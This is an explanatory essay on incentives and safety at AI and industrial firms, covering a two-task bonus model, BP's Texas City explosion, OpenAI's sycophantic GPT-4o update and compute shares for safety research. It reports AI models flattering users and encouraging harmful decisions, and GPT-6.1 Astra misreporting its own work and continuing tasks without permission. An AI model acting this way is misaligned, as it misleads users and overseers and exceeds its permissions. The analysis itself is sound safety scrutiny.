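She may also worry about keeping her job. *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026) reports a former engineer's claim that xAI dismissed him after he voiced concerns about Grok and wider AI risks. This is one man's allegation, and it does not show how xAI usually treats people who raise concerns. But colleagues who believe him may decide that speaking up is risky, whatever their bonus scheme rewards.

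### One employee, two tasks

Economists have studied jobs in which one task is easy to measure and another is not. Incentive pay affects what people work on as well as how hard they work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of teachers paid according to test scores, who may drill the basic skills on the test and neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

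A small example shows how strong this effect can be. An engineer puts effort $a$ into product work and effort $b$ into safety work. The company rewards her with $p$ for each unit of product work and $s$ for each unit of safety work. The effort costs her

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + b^2) + 0.5ab$$

The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is harder than the last. The final term means that effort on one task makes the other more tiring. She chooses $a$ and $b$ to make her reward minus this cost as large as possible. At the best choice, a little more of either task would earn exactly what it costs her, so

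$$p = a + 0.5b \qquad \text{and} \qquad s = b + 0.5a$$

Solving these two equations gives

$$a = \frac{p - 0.5s}{0.75} \qquad \text{and} \qquad b = \frac{s - 0.5p}{0.75}$$

With $s$ fixed at 0.6, the results are:

| Reward for product work, $p$ | Product work, $a$ | Safety work, $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 |

When the company raises $p$ from 1.0 to 1.2, she stops doing safety work, even though the reward for it hasn't fallen. Her total effort rises from 1.07 to 1.2, so her manager sees her working harder.

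The obvious remedy is to raise $s$. But if the company measures safety work badly, a large reward for it will depend mostly on luck, or will encourage her to improve the measure instead of safety. The company can also reduce $p$. Suppose that a unit of product work is worth 1.2 to the company and a unit of safety work is worth 1.6, but the company can't sensibly reward safety work at more than 0.6. If we subtract the engineer's cost of effort from the value of her work, the best reward for product work is

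$$p = 1.2 - 0.5\,(1.6 - 0.6) = 0.7$$

The net value is then 0.89, compared with 0.72 if the company pays the full 1.2. The company should therefore pay much less for product work than the work is worth, even if it can measure that work perfectly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus can be zero. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder to renovate a house. The owner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether he pays attention to detail. If the work is worthless without that attention, a bonus for punctuality does more harm than good, and the owner should pay a fixed price.

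Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite evidence that real companies behave this way. Some makers of electronic components employ their own sales staff, and others use independent representatives. The difficulty of measuring each person's sales is the best predictor of this choice, and companies that find it hard tend to employ their own staff. In fast food, franchise owners keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. Their explanation is that a manager on commission would neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that somebody else owns.

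Another solution is to give the two tasks to different people. Two engineers like the one above, each with both tasks and a $p$ of 1.2, would do 2.4 units of product work and no safety work. If each did only one of the tasks, they would do 1.2 units of product work and 0.6 units of safety work, and a further rise in $p$ would not affect the safety work. The best design in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model puts the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job and the hardest in another, and offers strong incentives only in the first. This is a good argument for a separate safety team with no product targets.

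It doesn't give that team any influence, though. Safety staff at X had trouble even finding out which team at xAI to contact. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers can use rules where they can't use rewards. For example, a company could forbid anyone to release a model until the safety team has finished testing it.

The worked example depends heavily on the assumption that the two tasks compete. If they help each other, the last term in the cost becomes $-0.5ab$, and raising $p$ from 1.0 to 1.2 *increases* safety work from 1.47 to 1.60. Some safety research does help the product, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Safety and product goals conflict more over work such as looking for a rare failure that customers would never notice.

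The example also assumes that nobody does safety work out of conviction, which is plainly false. (Holmstrom and Milgrom's own model is more generous, and has workers who enjoy their work up to a point and will do some of it for a fixed wage.) We can represent conviction as an extra reward, $c$, that the engineer gets from safety work itself:

$$b = \frac{s + c - 0.5p}{0.75}$$

If $c$ is 0.3, she still does 0.4 units of safety work when $p$ is 1.2. With conviction she starts with more safety work, but each increase in $p$ reduces it by as much as before.

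More seriously, this example omits that real executives use measures to find out whether things are going well, as well as to reward people. A bad measure can leave them reassured when they shouldn't be.

### BP before the Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting part of the plant. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes what BP measured and rewarded before the explosion.

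BP's main safety figure was the injury rate, which is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. It mostly reflects personal safety, such as whether people fall or crash vehicles. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions by keeping dangerous materials under control. A refinery can improve one while the other gets worse, and the Texas City refinery did:

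| | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Process safety tasks completed on time (target 90%) | 95% | 79% |
| Leaks and other losses of containment | 399 | 607 |

In July 2004, managers at the refinery told a visiting executive that their injury rate was the "best ever". That rate officially excludes deaths, and three workers died at the site that year. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far might also be the best ever.

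The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined all five of BP's American refineries and concluded that BP had mistaken a falling injury rate for a sign of acceptable process safety. Other companies also used injury rates in this way. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that senior BP executives had considered intervening further at the Texas City refinery but did not because the injury rate had improved.

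BP's pay scheme encouraged the same mistake. Half of the refinery's bonus depended on cost measures and 10% on safety, and in 2003–2004 the only safety measure was the injury rate. BP removed the completion of process safety tasks from the bonus formula in 2003, and the refinery's process safety manager said the completion rate had fallen since then.

The two-task model predicts this, but the evidence is one before-and-after comparison and one manager's opinion. BP had also been cutting budgets at a refinery that already had serious maintenance problems, and the site had five plant managers between 2001 and 2003. Any of this could have slowed the work. Restoring the measure might not have helped much either, because staff often ticked off safety steps they hadn't carried out.

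Consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion found that managers paid more attention to individual injuries because these, like budgets, immediately counted for or against them. Neglected equipment might not fail until somebody else was in charge. An AI executive who approves a risky release could be in a similar position if the benefits appear within a quarter and the harm takes years to appear.

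BP had a separate process safety group at Texas City, with a manager and four coordinators. It collected the right kind of information, including overdue inspections and tests of relief valves, but none of its measures affected anyone's contract or bonus. The review panel described such groups across BP as "a number of weak process safety voices". Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution of separate jobs does not address this weakness.

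After accidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, BP's own task force had also warned about incentives. It blamed a focus on short-term cost cutting, reinforced by the targets in managers' performance contracts. In 2010, after the Texas City explosion, BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Insurance Journal (2012) reports that BP and Transocean, the rig's operator, had again focused on injury rates, and that a federal investigator saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) later found that individual performance plans still lacked measures of process safety.

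An AI company could make the same mistake as BP by treating a good refusal rate, or a year with few minor incidents, as evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. Refinery engineers already knew that overdue inspections and broken alarms were signs of danger, and only had to persuade people to act on them. AI researchers are in a harder position in this respect, because they are still trying to find out which warning signs to measure.

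### Security and executive pay at Microsoft

Microsoft has tried to correct its incentives by tying part of its senior leaders' pay to security goals. In 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, said the company's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Soon afterwards, Tom Warren of the Verge reported the pay change and said that Microsoft was also making security the top priority for every employee.

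Cybersecurity has a measurement problem similar to that of AI safety. Customers notice new features at once, while the result of good security is mostly that attacks fail. Tying senior leaders' pay to security makes more sense than tying only the security team's pay to it, because the leaders decide how many engineers work on security and whether to delay a product.

There is little evidence that Microsoft's change to executives' pay has worked. Its *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports "significant progress" on the Secure Future Initiative, a programme of security improvements, and names security as one of the company's three priorities, alongside quality and AI innovation, but this is Microsoft's own assessment. Microsoft also announced the initiative in November 2023, before it changed executives' pay, so any progress might have happened without the change.

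Other rewards have changed too. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, received $96.5 million in 2025, compared with about $18 million in 2015, according to Windows Central. The board's compensation committee praised him and his team for making Microsoft "a clear artificial intelligence leader", and mentioned security later in the same sentence as one way the company would grow, though word order in a letter is weak evidence of what a board values. In the two-task example, the amount of safety work depends on the reward for safety, $s$, relative to the reward for product work, $p$. To keep safety work from falling, $s$ has to rise by at least half as much as $p$. If the company raises $s$ from 0.6 to 0.7 and $p$ from 1.0 to 1.5, the engineer stops doing safety work, even though the company now pays more for it.

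A better test of Microsoft's scheme would be to compare how quickly the company fixed serious security flaws before and after 2024, and do the same for similar companies that didn't change their executives' pay.

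## Why did OpenAI release the sycophantic GPT-4o update?

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to give everyone a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users in an A/B test liked it. Some staff who had tried it thought it felt slightly off, but they had no figures to support this. OpenAI released the update and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains in unusual detail how it made the decision and admits that the decision was wrong.

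One user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. More seriously, the model also fuelled people's anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledges that this can be a safety problem, for example for users who are mentally unwell or emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

### Which checks could stop a launch

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI tested the update. It is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Staff made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then tried these on some users, and a version they called HH won.

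OpenAI's own account describes the checks as follows:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update | Launch-blocking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good | Not described as such |
| Expert testing ("vibe checks") | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some thought it slightly off | No |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported | Yes |
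| A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, usage | Users liked it | Not described as such |

A launch-blocking evaluation is a test that a model must pass before the company will release it. OpenAI also had tests for deception and hallucination, but it mostly used them to track progress rather than to block launches. It had no deployment test for sycophancy.

The tests that could block a release mainly checked for misuse by people who wanted to do harm. But a sycophantic model can harm users who have no bad intentions, for example by telling someone that their plan to stop taking their medication is brave. No rule required executives to hold the update back, though they could have done so for any reason.

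### How thumbs-up ratings changed the training

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

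A simplified version with two signals shows how this can happen. Let $w$ be the weight on users' ratings:

$$\text{reward} = (1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}} + w\,r_{\text{ratings}}$$

OpenAI has not published its weights or scores, so these are invented. Someone asks about a bad business plan. The primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The frank answer is ahead by 0.2 on the primary signal and behind by 0.4 on ratings, so it gets the higher reward only if

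$$0.2\,(1-w) > 0.4\,w, \quad \text{which means} \quad w < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Training makes the model franker at a weight of 0.3 but more flattering at 0.4, even though the primary signal still gives flattery the same low score.

The same arithmetic shows why testing each change separately may not help. Suppose three changes each shift 12% of the weight towards things that favour agreeable answers. Any one of them leaves the frank answer ahead, but together they shift 36% and put the flattering answer ahead. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before combining them, and thinks something like this went wrong. The update also included changes to the chatbot's memory and the freshness of its data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

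This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

Ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users rate an answer just after reading it, and if it praised a bad business plan, they may not find out for months. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the update, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

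### Good figures against a vague warning

OpenAI says that in making its final decision, it weighed good evaluation and A/B test results against the "subjective flags" of expert testers. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

The good results were weaker evidence than they looked. None of the offline evaluations measured sycophancy, so they could not have given much warning of it. If users enjoy flattery, the A/B test was misleading, since sycophancy would improve an update's results. Only the testers had evidence that bore directly on the problem.

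The testers' doubts deserved more weight if they rarely had doubts about sound updates. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural flaw, and testers have doubts about 60% of flawed updates and 15% of sound ones. A warning then raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 31%. The A/B result should not lower that chance much if flattering updates do as well with users as good ones. But if testers also complain about half of all sound updates, a warning raises the chance to only about 12%, and launching looks much more reasonable. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers' complaints turn out to be unfounded, so it is hard to judge how careless the decision was at the time.

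It is also unclear how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some were concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off and was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if staff discussed sycophancy on Slack but did not record it as a finding of the formal test. In that case, the people who made the decision may have received a vaguer warning than their colleagues were giving each other.

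OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but that work was not yet part of the deployment process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that work on sycophancy tests was under way, and that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI could therefore have delayed HH until it had a rough test for what worried its testers, rather than choosing between their judgement and the metrics.

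The delay would have had a commercial cost. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were more likely to come back daily to HH, and daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that the company aims for healthy engagement and tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. But people may also return because a chatbot flatters them. HH's figures would have pleased executives whether they wanted growth or a more useful product, so the decision does not show which motive mattered more.

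### Four days in public

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users started complaining right away. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

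One defence of the decision is that a company can learn by releasing an update quickly and rolling it back quickly. OpenAI argues that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real use helps it notice subtle problems, such as changes in tone. This argument has some merit, because two days of public use settled a question that the review process had left open, and a company can withdraw a chatbot update much more easily than a car or a drug. If OpenAI held back every update until nobody had doubts, users would also wait longer for improvements, including safer models.

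OpenAI's own testers had already suspected a problem with the update, but the company confirmed it only by releasing the update in a product with 500 million weekly users. The A/B test had also exposed real users to the update, on a small scale, and its results wrongly favoured the release. Public ridicule revealed the problem, but ridicule works best on failures that are obvious and funny, and a user whom a chatbot has persuaded that he is a prophet is unlikely to report a fault.

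The best evidence against this defence is that the version OpenAI returned to, a late March update called GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. GG had been in use for about a month without a similar uproar. In March, Altman and other leaders had received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

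OpenAI adjusted the system prompt of the model that remained, though it says such changes have less effect than retraining. GPT-4o stayed the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not attribute these cases to HH, which was in use for only a few days, and nobody can say how many would have happened with a less flattering chatbot. But rolling back an update can't undo any harm it has already done, and it helps even less if the older version has the same fault.

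### Has OpenAI blocked launches since?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release, and announce even subtle updates. The volunteer trials partly weaken the argument that a company must release a model to learn from real use, because they allow such learning while exposing far fewer people.

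OpenAI soon introduced tests for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a score for how sycophantic an answer is. The company also used this score as a reward signal in training.

| Model | Sycophancy score on prepared conversations (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

For the fast model, this is a 64% fall. OpenAI trained the model to improve such a score, so Goodhart's law is a reason for caution. But sycophancy also fell in early A/B tests with real users, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones, so the improvement was not confined to the prepared conversations. If the same method scored both the tests and the prepared conversations, part of the improvement might still come from the model learning to satisfy the grader.

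OpenAI said in October 2025 that new evaluation sets and work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. That month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. By then OpenAI had a better test for sycophancy, but it still had a commercial reason to be lenient about it.

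Better evidence of blocking comes from September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but was not always honest about what it had done, and sometimes continued a task without asking permission. This is a real change from 2025, when OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes new alignment evaluations that can block even internal use of a model. The company introduced them as part of stricter controls on a model with strong hacking abilities.

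However, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse in two evaluations, so the people who wanted to stop its launch had scores to support their case. The harder part of the 2025 promise was to stop a launch when the only evidence against it was people's impressions.

The closest example of OpenAI overruling favourable A/B results out of caution is its erotic chatbot. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, says the company shelved the project indefinitely in March 2026 after employees and investors raised concerns about minors and emotional dependence. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research first because there was little hard data on the effects. The company does seem to have acted cautiously without first measuring the harm. But investors' concerns are also a commercial reason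 to stop, and the article doesn't mention any favourable A/B results.

In August 2026, OpenAI faced a choice more like the one over HH. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an update to ChatGPT's models, reports a test in which simulated users try to draw the model into harmful conversations about self-harm. The share of the model's messages that complied with policy fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so violations roughly tripled. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but released the model anyway, because online experiments had shown no increase in bad responses. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the test and the experiments disagreed.

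This decision was better than the one in 2025 in one respect, because the online experiments tested for the harm itself, whereas the A/B test of HH had mostly measured whether users were pleased. The offline test is also deliberately difficult, so a 9.9% failure rate does not mean that one in ten real messages is dangerous. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of ChatGPT's traffic, and the card does not give the size of the online experiments, so readers can't tell whether the experiments would have detected a threefold rise. OpenAI had promised to act on proxy measurements even when A/B tests look good, but here it trusted the online results over the offline proxy.

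The same card has no section on sycophancy, though it does test emotional reliance. OpenAI may still run sycophancy tests internally. There is no clear public case of testers' impressions alone stopping an update that had good quantitative results. OpenAI may have stopped other updates because testers disliked them, but a company has little reason to announce a minor update it never released.

### How common is sycophancy now?

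Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy in unusual detail. Researchers took a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from distinct users, and found roughly 38,000 in which someone wanted advice on what to do in their own life. Another Claude model judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

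It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. In relationship advice, for example, Claude sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Claude was also sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back (18%) as when they didn't (9%). (These two rates don't quite fit an overall figure of 9%. Users pushed back in at least 15% of conversations, which would make it about 10%.)

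Anthropic decided to work on relationship advice first, although the rate of sycophancy was higher for spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, and sycophantic relationship advice made up about 3%, a third of all the sycophancy found. According to ThePrint, spirituality made up less than 5% of guidance conversations, and sycophantic spiritual advice less than 2%. ThePrint adds that in some of these cases, Claude played a fortune teller and went along with the predictions that users wanted. It is debatable whether this role-play is sycophancy, but a classifier has to count it one way or the other.

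The researchers used situations in which users had pushed back to write artificial training conversations about relationships. Claude Opus 4.7 then had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship advice, and it improved in other areas too. Anthropic cautions that much else changed between the two models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. The automated judge may also misclassify conversations, although staff checked a small number by hand. These percentages can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.145 or 0.052, which come from a different scale and different conversations.

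Anthropic tested the new models by giving them the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and checking whether they could change course. It found those conversations through its thumbs-up and thumbs-down button, which sends the company the whole exchange. OpenAI had used the same kind of button to reward answers that people liked, but Anthropic judged the new models' answers by other criteria.

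## How much of a company's research goes to safety?

In July 2023, OpenAI made a promise about resources, which should have been easier to check than the promises about model testing it made almost two years later, after the GPT-4o update. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, led the team.

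### A fifth of what?

In July 2023, OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date", which excludes the far larger amount it has acquired since. It was also unclear whether the team would have a fifth of those chips for all four years or a fixed quantity of computing to spread over that time.

The difference is large. If OpenAI had 100 chips in the first year and doubled the number every year, it would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 chip-years of computing over four years.

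| What the pledge might mean | Chip-years for the team | Share of four years' compute |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute as it grows | 300 | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, for four years | 80 | 5.3% |
| One year's use of a fifth of the 2023 chips, spread over four years | 20 | 1.3% |

The chip numbers are invented, but the pattern would be the same at any fast-growing company. On the narrowest reading of its promise, OpenAI could have kept it by giving the team little more than 1% of its compute.

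OpenAI seems to have given its Superalignment team less compute than it promised, on any natural reading of the promise. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never got close to a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike, who resigned that month, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then dissolved the team, which was about ten months old, and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

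Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike's statement supports their main point, that the team wanted more compute than it received. The size of the shortfall is harder to determine because OpenAI never published figures for the team's use. In those ten months the team still produced *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and Anthropic's agents were using that paper's set-up in 2026. A team can evidently do influential work with less compute than it was promised, though nobody knows what this team would have done with the full amount.

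### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI did by publishing a figure for the compute it actually used. On 17 September, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, it published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as saying it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Chips are expensive and use a lot of electricity, so a company would find it harder to misstate how many it has than how much thought its researchers give to safety.

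Classifying how each chip was used is the hard part of this measurement. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the main exclusions. Anthropic did not count work that improves both safety and capability, or the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are models that screen for misuse. Anthropic therefore calls the 6% a conservative estimate. It adds that safety research usually needs much less compute than training an advanced model, so the share does not represent its total effort on safety.

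These points are fair, but the estimate is conservative only if everything in the safety category belongs there. Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations to monitor such figures, but it had not yet done so when it published the 6% figure. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

Press reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. According to IT之家, safety took about 12% of the compute used for AI research carried out by AI. According to EconoTimes, AI-driven research accounted for about 12% of all Anthropic's research compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety research. Anyone quoting 12% as a measure of Anthropic's safety effort would first need to check which meaning is correct.

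A week is also a short sample. Suppose a company has 100 research chips, with 6 used for safety research and 40 for one large training run. When the run ends and its chips go to serving customers, safety's share of research compute rises to 6 in 60, or 10%, without any more safety work being done. Anthropic's later decision to delay training its next model could raise safety's share in the same way. A company that wanted a flattering figure could choose a week when the share was high, although there is no evidence that Anthropic did.

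Critics have been more interested in the compute that doesn't go to safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in October between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin's complaints included Anthropic's heavy use of compute to speed up AI research and its deals for $500 billion worth of compute. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for a slowdown. He pointed to things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, such as strict filters against bioweapons questions. He also argued that Anthropic has far more influence on how other companies behave if its models are among the best.

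If he is right about influence, a company may have to accept a low safety share to gain it. But the same argument would justify a share of 1% nearly as well as 6%, because a company can always say that it needs more capabilities research to keep up.

Others want a minimum. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra, the best public model in October 2026, scored 169. The figure of a quarter comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. The comparison is loose because people who build nuclear plants know what to buy, such as containment buildings and spare cooling systems, while AI researchers are still trying to find out what would work. A quarter of the compute might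 be far too little, or more than they could use well.

### Accounting for every chip

A minimum or maximum share is only useful if outsiders can check it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how they might do so. Dean and Larsen belong to the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress and proposes policies. Their main aim is to let a company prove that it has slowed down by limiting the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research.

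The company would start by logging every job that runs on its chips, with the number of chip-hours. For a research job, the log would include its owner, the type of chip, when it ran, and its code and data. It would also record which AI agent started the job and which jobs and agents it started in turn, so that an auditor could trace automated work back to its origin. For customers' use, the log would include the model, the amount of text and whether any of that text is used in training. It would also include the transcript, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep one.

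Next, the company would convert the hours into a common unit, since a new chip does more computation in an hour than an old one. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs into capabilities and everything else. The company would also estimate how much compute was idle, for example because machines were being repaired or new ones were not yet in use.

It would then publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, with an account of its methods and likely errors. Dean and Larsen want each report to include short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, which the company would draw at random in proportion to their compute. This is a clever check. If a tenth of the compute in that category really belonged to capabilities research, the chance that at least one misfiled project would appear among the 30 is

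$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$$

A reader would still have to recognise it from the description, and the company would have written the description.

Dean and Larsen want companies to report through channels where a false statement has consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, and moving later to financial filings or direct regulation.

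Finally, an outside auditor would check the report. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides this into two jobs. The auditor has to confirm that the chips it can see are doing what the company claims, and that there are no others. A perfect log of 90% of a company's chips is not much use if the company does its forbidden work on the remaining 10%, or on rented chips.

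Here is Dean and Larsen's example of a company before and after it shifts compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

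Suppose that all the "other research" is safety research. Before the shift, its share of research compute is

$$\frac{4}{64 + 4} \approx 5.9\%$$

which happens to be very close to Anthropic's estimate. Now suppose the company and its auditor disagree about projects that use five points of compute. If those projects move from capabilities to safety, the share becomes

$$\frac{4 + 5}{59 + 9} \approx 13\%$$

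The company's safety share has more than doubled, although nobody has changed what they are working on. Its capabilities research has fallen only from 64% of all compute to 59%. The same disagreement is therefore a small problem for limiting capabilities research but a very big one for measuring how much safety research a company does.

Counting the misuse classifiers as safety work would have a similar effect, giving safety 8 points out of 72, or 11%. A company could honestly publish 6%, 11% or 13% for the same week.

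The share can also exaggerate a real change. After the shift in the table, "other research" takes 11 of 30 points of research compute, or about 37%. The share has risen sixfold, but the company is doing less than three times as much of this research. Most of the rise comes from the cut in capabilities research. That cut may well make people safer, but it isn't progress in safety research.

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic procedure would be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to evade it. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to evade it. If that means six percentage points of a company's total compute, an auditor could easily tell 64% from 19%, but the true figure behind a reported 4% for other research could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

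In the blog post introducing *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail. They roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic would rather stop companies from using their newest models internally than limit their compute for AI R&D. In reply, elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think a compute limit would be about as good or slightly better, and that combining the two would be best if politics allowed it. They expect a compute limit to slow AI development sooner, and restrictions on internal use to bring more benefit in the long run.

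### Research that helps with both

These calculations are difficult mostly because some work improves both safety and capability. In weak-to-strong supervision, for example, a weak supervisor trains a much stronger model. If researchers find a way to do this reliably, they could use it to make the model honest about work that nobody can check, but also to make the model better at that work and sell the result.

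Dean and Larsen would count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if the work also benefits safety. If mixed work were exempt, a company with a limit on capabilities research could find a safety benefit in almost any experiment and continue as before.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, defend a similar approach. They think exempting work that speeds up AI is much worse than restricting work that doesn't. They point out that the most robust rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities, but they prefer a narrower one, partly because it leaves companies free to spend the rest of their compute on safety. If auditors found it too hard to decide what qualifies as safety research, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exemption for it. They don't worry much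 about how to classify work that uses little compute, since it hardly affects the total.

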